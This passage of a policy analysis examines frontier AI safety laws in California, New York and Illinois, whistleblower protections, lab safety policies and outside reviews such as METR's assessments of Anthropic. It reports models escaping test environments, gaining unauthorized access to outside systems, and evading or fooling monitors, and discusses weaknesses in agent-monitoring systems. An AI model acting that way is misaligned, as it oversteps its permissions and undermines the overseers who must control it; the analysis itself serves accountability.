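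In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on 18 November, after what his office called "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Its recommendations include wider incident reporting and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

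Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 followed on 7 December. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes the bill, which would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the escapes of summer 2026. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which would close the gap in SB 53's rule on summaries.

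An hour after discovering that a model has escaped, a company may not know where it went or what it did. But an early warning with few details could still let a victim disconnect its systems, and SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports as they learn more.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the bill and reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. But Congress might block it. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced the draft.

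### Whistleblowers

If a company doesn't report an incident, an employee who saw it may be the only person who can. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but it doesn't have to be correct. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

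These protections are strong for the people they cover. If Fernhill fired a safety tester three weeks after she wrote to the Attorney General, she would have to show that the letter was probably a contributing factor. Fernhill would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A judge could temporarily block the dismissal during the case and order Fernhill to pay her legal fees if she won. Large developers must also share reports from their anonymous internal channels with officers and directors every quarter, but must withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it.

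The main criticism of the whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Fernhill's safety tester clearly qualifies, but the engineer who maintains its servers may not, even if she is the first to notice a model sending data outside the company. A contractor hired to attack the model and find its weaknesses does not qualify, because the act covers only employees. According to the California Assembly, the July 2025 version of the bill protected "employees and contractors". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

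"Illusion" is too strong a word, given the protection the safety tester gets. The engineer also has some protection, because SB 53 preserves other employees' rights under an older section of California's labor code. But that section covers only reports of lawbreaking, while a covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law. If the state is right that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, an engineer who revealed it could not cite the missing report as a violation. She would have to find another law the company had broken, and might have to do so before deciding whether it was safe to speak.

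Even a covered employee could have trouble reporting an incident like that one as a danger, because she would need reasonable cause to believe that it involved a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars would apply again. The labor provisions are slightly broader because they count stolen weights as a critical safety incident when the theft causes property damage, not only when it injures someone. This widens the group of employees whose job is to deal with such incidents, but it does not lower the threshold for reporting a danger.

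Bauer-Kahan's bill would strengthen California's whistleblower protections. Illinois's law already goes further than the other two on reports inside the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which lists internal whistleblower duties among the law's distinguishing features.

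## What a legal duty adds when the labs already publish

SB 53 newly required incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk, but the leading labs were already publishing safety policies and model cards, its best-known requirements. Because the law also lets labs describe their own approach without setting a standard, one could argue that it adds little or nothing for them.

### Where the argument comes from

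Much of the argument that labs already do what the law requires comes from people who wanted the law. Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said in TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law* that companies were "already doing the stuff that we ask them to do". In response to a claim that developers would leave New York over the RAISE Act, Encode wrote that the act's requirements were "largely consistent with voluntary commitments" companies had already made. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow".

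The bill's resemblance to what labs already do helped it pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law.

Few of these people conclude that the law is pointless. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, comes closer. It supports a narrow disclosure law, but in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* it warns that the reporting could become "a mere administrative formality". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

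The leading labs already published these documents, but Google and xAI each published a model card weeks late in 2025, and Billen said that some companies were starting to "skimp". California sets no standard for what the documents say, although New York will require more detail from January 2027.

A legal duty still adds something when a lab already publishes, because the same words have different consequences in a voluntary document and a required one. Fernhill, the invented lab, could have deleted its safety policy in 2025 without breaking any frontier AI law, but doing so in 2026 would break one.

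### Staying in, and who else comes in

A main reason Anthropic (2025) gave for endorsing SB 53 was that competition might push labs to disclose less, and a common duty would stop them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all issued new versions of their policies, and OpenAI published cards even for small updates. This is consistent with the argument, but nobody can observe what the labs would have done without the law. Google and xAI both began publishing cards on release day in November 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect. They may have been preparing for the law or responding to criticism.

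The law also requires a lab to keep a policy online, but the lab can still weaken or remove commitments in it, as Anthropic did when it gave up its commitment to pause.

Supporters also expect the law to reach companies that publish less. xAI is the best example. The day before SB 53 took effect, it issued a framework citing the act, but the next version appears to omit two of the ten subjects California requires.

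There is little evidence beyond xAI. The companies that the law clearly covers had all published some kind of policy before 2026. Several companies that promised a policy at Seoul but did not produce one, such as Mistral AI, may be below California's compute threshold. The law therefore seems to have made companies that published inconsistently do so more regularly, but it has done little about companies that publish nothing.

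### False statements and comparisons

British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in 2025, but they had no penalty to invoke. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy in 2026, it could cite a statute. OpenAI answered publicly and, in the first dispute, admitted that its wording was ambiguous. This is modest evidence that legal force makes a company explain itself.

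There is less evidence that the ban on false statements has added much so far. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only older laws, which evidently already cover some false statements. SB 53 does allow much larger penalties than those laws.

Published policies could also matter in lawsuits unrelated to SB 53, as Transformer pointed out, because they help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care". Suppose a criminal uses Fernhill's model in an attack and the victims sue. Their lawyer shows the jury that five rivals' policies promise to test for that kind of attack before release, while Fernhill's doesn't. The jury might well conclude that Fernhill was careless. Voluntary policies can serve the same purpose, but a mandate makes it harder for a company to avoid publishing one.

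SB 53 requires Fernhill to publish the precautions it has chosen and then take them. Brookings overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as creating a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate, because a duty of care would require Fernhill to take reasonable precautions.

A mandate should also make documents easier to compare. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that model cards vary so much that some models can falsely seem safer than others. If Fernhill publishes one reassuring test result while a rival publishes twenty, three of them alarming, the rival looks more dangerous because it disclosed more.

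California's list of ten required subjects lets a reader check what a policy omits, such as the sections missing from xAI's. The list does not help a reader compare results, because each lab still chooses its own tests and thresholds. Comparison is also harder than it was in 2025 because Anthropic and OpenAI have split their commitments between a document the law requires and a voluntary one.

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic asked for a law that would require "greater detail about the tests, evaluations, and mitigations" that developers undertake. A company that already publishes long model cards has a commercial reason to want this, since the rule would cost its rivals more. By asking for more detail, Anthropic also acknowledged that SB 53 requires less than it could.

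### Whether legal duties make promises vaguer

The opposite worry is that the law does change what labs write, for the worse. Suppose Fernhill is choosing between two promises:

- "Before each release, three outside biologists will test the model for ten working days with its safeguards off."
- "We involve outside experts in testing where appropriate."

Fernhill releases five models a year and expects to run out of time for the full ten days on one release in ten. If it makes the precise promise, it will break it about once every two years:

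5 × 1/10 = 0.5 broken promises a year

With fines of up to $1 million per breach, the expected penalty is at most $500,000 a year, even if the state catches every breach. The loose promise carries no expected penalty. Fernhill's biologists may do the same work either way, but its lawyers will prefer the loose wording.

The $500,000 penalty alone gives developers little reason to keep their policies vague, because it is 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Their lawyers may worry more about other lawsuits, where a broken written promise would be useful evidence against the company. But New York's requirement for detail gives developers a reason to be specific.

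The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A correction period would make precise promises less risky. A company could use it to post a missing web page, but if Fernhill missed a test, it could not go back and test the model before customers started using it.

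The policies themselves offer some evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarized the labs' 2025 policies in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which more than 100 experts review research on AI risks. The table compares those summaries with the labs' 2026 documents.

| Company | 2025 policy | 2026 document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At Critical, halt development until safeguards meet a set standard | Legal framework assigns no particular safeguards to any tier |
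| xAI | Thresholds based on scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Refers to tiers but gives no figures |
| Anthropic | Numbered safety levels, each with required protections | Voluntary policy has planned measures for each threshold; promise to pause is gone |
| Meta | Covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons; stop development of "critical" models | Adds loss of control; names the executives who decide on releases |

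OpenAI's case is the best evidence for the worry. The company kept the stricter consequences in its voluntary policy but left them out of the document it designated for California, as a company that feared being held to precise promises would. But OpenAI may have had another reason, because the California document also serves as a public summary for the EU.

xAI's change is harder to attribute to the law. Its December 2025 framework, which it had already written with SB 53 in mind, still promised an outline of numerical thresholds. The figures were missing only in June, so legal exposure alone had not been enough to remove them six months earlier.

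Anthropic's retreat is poor evidence for this worry, because the change was to a voluntary policy that the state probably can't enforce, and the company blamed competition. Meta's framework became more specific about who decides and when a changed model needs a new report, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were right.

In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording was already common. The law has probably influenced which promises companies put where the state can enforce them, but there is much less reason to think it made their promises vaguer overall.

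### Little evidence that safety policies work

All of these arguments assume that safety policies are worth having, but Bengio and colleagues judged the policies' effectiveness "uncertain". Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their policies, partly because most policies are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to say in detail how such laws would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

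There is some evidence that safety policies affect what companies do. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds. This supports having such policies but complicates the case for mandating them, since the companies acted before California required them to have a policy.

Evidence on the risk itself will take much longer, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 2 percent a year without safety policies and 1 percent with them. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then:

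without policies: 0.98^10 ≈ 82 percent

with policies: 0.99^10 ≈ 90 percent

Ten years without a disaster would be likely whether or not the policies had halved the risk, so researchers could learn almost nothing from that record about the policies' effect. They will have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often models escape from test environments or how long outside testers need to defeat a safeguard.

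SB 53 is partly meant to produce better evidence, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend it as a way to collect the facts that later rules will need. On that view, the law can be useful even if it doesn't change what the labs do, as long as someone learns from the documents. The Reason Foundation is more skeptical but sets the same condition. It says the filings could bury real warnings in "bureaucratic sludge" unless the Office of Emergency Services analyzes them.

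### The cost of complying

The trade groups called it unnecessary to send the state a summary of internal risk every three months, and feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal the summaries from the state. The Reason Foundation complained that developers must file each quarter "even when nothing has changed". The trade groups also thought 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident.

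Some of this is less burdensome than it sounds, since developers can set a different reasonable schedule and amend their incident reports later. Theft is a more serious concern, because a collection of honest accounts of how models evade their monitors would be valuable to an attacker, and a state emergency office may have weaker security than a leading lab.

Investigating what a model did is a separate expense. According to Semafor, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, because the investigators needed AI models to analyze the evidence. OpenAI covered the cost. SB 53 doesn't require such investigations, and $400,000 is only 0.08 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the strictest duties begin, but it would be a large sum for a university group or small nonprofit that wanted to check a lab's account without the lab's money.

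It is difficult to argue both that the law changes nothing and that it costs a great deal. If Fernhill already tests its models and publishes the results, it pays mainly for lawyers and duplicate paperwork, such as the labs' separate compliance frameworks. That cost is real but small beside the cost of testing. If the law is expensive because Fernhill has to start testing, it has changed Fernhill's practice in an important way.

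Semafor also complains that AI laws become outdated "almost immediately". But in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can track. His argument fits California's law well, because its ten subjects don't specify a particular test and so need no amendment when a better one appears.

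The legal duty to publish may weaken as training becomes more efficient, because SB 53 relies on a compute threshold. The Reason Foundation cites a rule of thumb that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect would need only a quarter as many by September 2028, and its developer might not have to publish anything about it.

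### Conflicting state rules

Some critics like the contents of SB 53 but object that a state enacted it. Omaar (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, wrote that the same provisions could have been real but imperfect progress as a federal law, and that a state version fragments the national market. Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Another objection is about democracy, because most customers of American technology companies cannot vote in California, yet in practice all those companies now live under its rules unless Congress overrides them, according to the R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor*.

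In autumn 2025 it was reasonable to fear that state laws would conflict. New York's original act used a spending test, and a Michigan bill would have dropped the compute threshold and covered any company that had spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws that states later adopted as nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

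The remaining conflicts are modest. Illinois will require audits, New York requires more detail, and the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. California and Illinois bar their cities from passing their own rules, but New York's act doesn't address this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so New York City could in theory add a fourth set of rules. The Michigan bill, still pending in June 2026, would create a sharper conflict if it passed as written.

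All three states will also accept equivalent federal standards in place of some of their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to go further and treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have given the public less information, because the Code does not require companies to publish their full policies.

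### Whether federal law should override the states

The industry mostly came to support a legal duty. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, when Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised it but said federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork", and Meta called it "a positive step". Anthropic argued for a state law in the meantime because advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

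If the state laws are overridden, how much the public loses will depend on what replaces them. Two federal efforts to curb such laws in 2025 included no requirement that labs publish anything. Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

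A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, apparently the Great American AI Act, offers more in exchange for overriding state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. If the federal duty were as strong as California's, a lab could write one policy for the whole country and readers would lose little. If it were weaker, California couldn't enforce its stronger duty for three years.

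The White House has also released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leading AI companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. If it replaced state law, it would bring back the weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which companies faced no penalty for publishing nothing.

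Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress can learn from them. CSIS calls the states "test beds", and Singer, Bateman and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. But the more alike the three laws are, the less anyone can learn by comparing them. The main difference is that Illinois will require audits from 2028. A three-year federal override starting in 2027 could end that requirement before the first auditor reported.

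Congress may not act that quickly. Londono (2026) observed after the November elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules but that a bill could face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A federal law much stricter than SB 53 is therefore unlikely for now, and the states' requirements remain in force until some bill passes.

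## What outside audits and fuller disclosure would add

Under SB 53, most readers have only the company's own account of its safety work. A stronger law could require companies to give them fuller details of each test, or a step-by-step argument that a model is safe enough. It could also let outsiders examine confidential evidence, or have auditors check that the company followed its policy. These measures would differ in whom they inform and how much they cost.

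| Measure | Who learns more | What they learn | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller test methods and results | Everyone, including rivals and attackers | Whether a test supports the company's conclusion | Hints for attackers; test questions that later models can learn |
| Published risk reports | Everyone | Why the company accepts the remaining risk | Months of staff time; embarrassing admissions |
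| Confidential access | A few reviewers, and the public through their verdict | What the unpublished evidence shows | More people who hold trade secrets |
| Audits of adherence | The auditor, and whoever may read the findings | Whether the company did what it promised | Fees, record keeping and staff time |

### Fuller test details

Suppose Fernhill, the invented lab, reports that biology graduates did no better on a test with its model than with a search engine. It could also disclose how many graduates took part, how long they had, how examiners marked their work, and whether it had switched off the model's refusals. An outside biologist could then judge whether the test was sound. Publishing the graduates' transcripts would help her more but might also help an attacker. If Fernhill published the questions, its next model could learn the answers from the internet, so the company would have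 to write a new test.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of detail matters more at present than checking companies' claims, because their public claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for an auditor or anyone else to verify or disprove. She works at METR, so she has a stake in the demand for outside investigations.

Rival labs would be among the main readers of fuller disclosures. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies already study each other's model cards for practical ideas on problems such as monitoring, but the cards seldom give enough detail to help much. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult, so publication is the main channel. Publishing more would also involve scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from faster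 development.

The argument for disclosure is strong for techniques that only make a model safer, but weaker for details of training. A method that makes a model easier to control may also make it a better product, and rivals could then use the method without having to develop it. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out complete openness. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

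### Reports that argue a model is safe

A model card mostly lists results. In a risk report, which SB 53 doesn't require, a developer uses those results to argue for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe and pervasive kind, and that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had missed one. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

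With the argument laid out like this, a critic can attack a single step. Suppose Fernhill puts the chance that its model has a harmful hidden goal at one in 50, the chance that its monitors would miss the resulting behavior at one in 10, and the chance that a missed case would end in catastrophe at one in 20:

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

If an outside tester showed that the monitors miss half of such behavior, the total would rise to one in 2,000. Someone else might object to the multiplication itself, because a model with a hidden goal may be unusually good at fooling monitors, which would make one in 10 the wrong number to use. Neither critic could make these objections if Fernhill had published only the word "low".

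Risk reports can also reveal facts that no model card would contain. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and revealed an internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release and that may therefore never need a model card.

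A company that publishes such information gets bad press that companies publishing nothing avoid, which is a reason to require risk reports from every large developer if any have to write them. But a 186-page report can still rest on thin evidence, and the best way to check is to compare the published version with what an outside reviewer sees when given access inside the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

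METR has made that comparison several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it read the full version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that some supporting claims were weak.

METR was much more critical two months later. Anthropic had said in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". Its evidence was mainly a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited earlier research in which people had answered similar surveys inaccurately.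 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Some arithmetic shows why 16 people are too few. Suppose one in 50 of Fernhill's engineers has found that the model can do the whole of their job. If Fernhill surveys 16 engineers at random, the chance that it misses all of those who have found this is:

(49/50)^16 ≈ 72 percent

So Fernhill would probably hear a unanimous "no" even though some of its staff had seen the very thing it was asking about.

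METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The public had therefore received a correct conclusion with inadequate support, and readers had no good way to know either fact.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in their 20 October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with any confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the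 risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the rating could be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives.

A careful outsider might have reached some of these criticisms from the public version, but one depended on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. However, the reviewers saw only a fuller copy of Anthropic's own report and did not check the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing.

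### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

The public and private versions differed most clearly on automated research. Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubled rate of progress is part of a threshold in the company's voluntary policy. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

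Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about which side it was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what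 it had observed from current models.

METR had meanwhile carried out a deeper investigation at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

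Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

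The benchmarks are consistent with both 1.1 and 2.9, so they can't settle whether progress has doubled, and METR's judgment depended a good deal on other evidence. Most of that evidence isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and roughly what kind, but not the evidence itself.

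Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence showed which methods had sped up its research, publishing it might speed up everyone else's, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But a leading lab could give the same reason for withholding almost anything it preferred to keep private, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had redacted too much. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

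Public coverage also tends to drop caveats. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the caveats and still considered the finding significant, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

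Outside access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject matter probably explains the difference. How a lab controls its agents is sensitive, but how fast it is improving its models, and why, is close to the center of its business.

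### What access turns up, and what it risks

Preparing for outside review can lead a company to find problems it might otherwise have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR at METR's request, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad or worse, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

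In another exercise, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified the fixes. Outside auditors would need a second visit to confirm that such fixes worked.

Each outsider with access is also one more way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case and has since spent more on security. Still, someone who broke into a reviewer that works with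 four labs might get secrets from all four.

One remedy is for reviewers to work on the company's own equipment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, with company hardware, office space and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Confidential information can then stay inside the company, but the reviewers become more dependent on the company because it controls their computer access and office space.

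### The Illinois audit

METR reviews whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are right. An audit of adherence is narrower and checks only whether a company did what it promised in its policy. Fernhill's auditor would take the list of the year's releases and ask for the dated record of the virus test for each. The auditor might need only an afternoon to find that there is no record for the fourth model, which Fernhill released in June without the test.

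The same auditor could approve a dangerous policy if every record were in order, because she doesn't have to judge whether the policy's thresholds are sensible.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires such a check. Its law requires annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and urged Congress to pass something similar, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers and starts in 2028, at the same time as the state's requirement to publish a safety policy. Auditors will examine the developer's compliance and can read the unredacted policy. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 but dropped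 the idea.

The public's gain from an audit will depend on how much of the auditor's findings it can read. An auditor who thought Fernhill's missing June test immaterial could leave it out and still report that the company "complied in all material respects." A list of every departure from the company's promises, with its reasons, would let readers judge for themselves which ones matter. The list would reveal few trade secrets, because the promises are already public.

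The audits will also be only as useful as the commitments they check. An auditor can't test "We involve outside experts where appropriate," and the prospect of an audit gives companies another reason to write vaguely. An auditor who checks only OpenAI's legal framework may also miss the stricter rules in its voluntary policy. At almost no cost, Illinois could at least have auditors report which commitments were too vague to check.

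### The White House accord

There is a much earlier federal deadline, but no law backs it. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

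The companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards, so the first auditors may have to start with the companies' own rules.

The wording of the pledge also allows something short of an audit. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". If Fernhill signed and hired a biosecurity group to test its next model for three weeks, it would have a useful evaluator, but nobody would have checked whether it skipped the virus test in June. Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

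The accord is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments of 2024, which several companies ignored. Compliance is easier to track this time, because the accord covers six companies and its deadline is a few weeks away, while the Seoul commitments covered twenty companies and gave them nine months. By January it should be clear which companies have hired which auditors, though perhaps not what the auditors are allowed to see or publish.

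### Independence, skill and supply

Anthropic says it wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and who neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. These are good criteria, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight and transparency.

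METR is a useful test case because it is unusually careful. It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed all of this itself.

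The main pressure on METR therefore comes from its dependence on access, not from money. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A voluntary reviewer can only report that this happened, while an auditor with legal powers could insist on completing the check. This is probably the best argument for putting outside review into law.

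Companies also decide when to invite a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, under its own arrangements with the company.

For-profit auditors would have a different problem. If Fernhill chooses and pays its auditor and can hire another firm next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A consulting firm that also earned money from installing Fernhill's models for customers would have a stronger reason. The state could assign the auditor or require a change of firm every few years. Publishing the evidence helps here too because, as Cotra points out, nobody can tell a tough investigator from a friendly one when an evaluator gives only a verdict.

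The work also requires skills that are seldom found together. Checking that every release has a dated test record is ordinary auditing that an accounting firm could do. Judging whether the test was any good requires someone who knows how models can hide their abilities. The Illinois audits lean towards checking records, while METR's reviews almost entirely judge the quality of the tests.

As for supply, METR's autumn assessment gives a rough idea of the numbers. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. If each of the six companies that Reuters named had three investigations of that size every year, the total would be:

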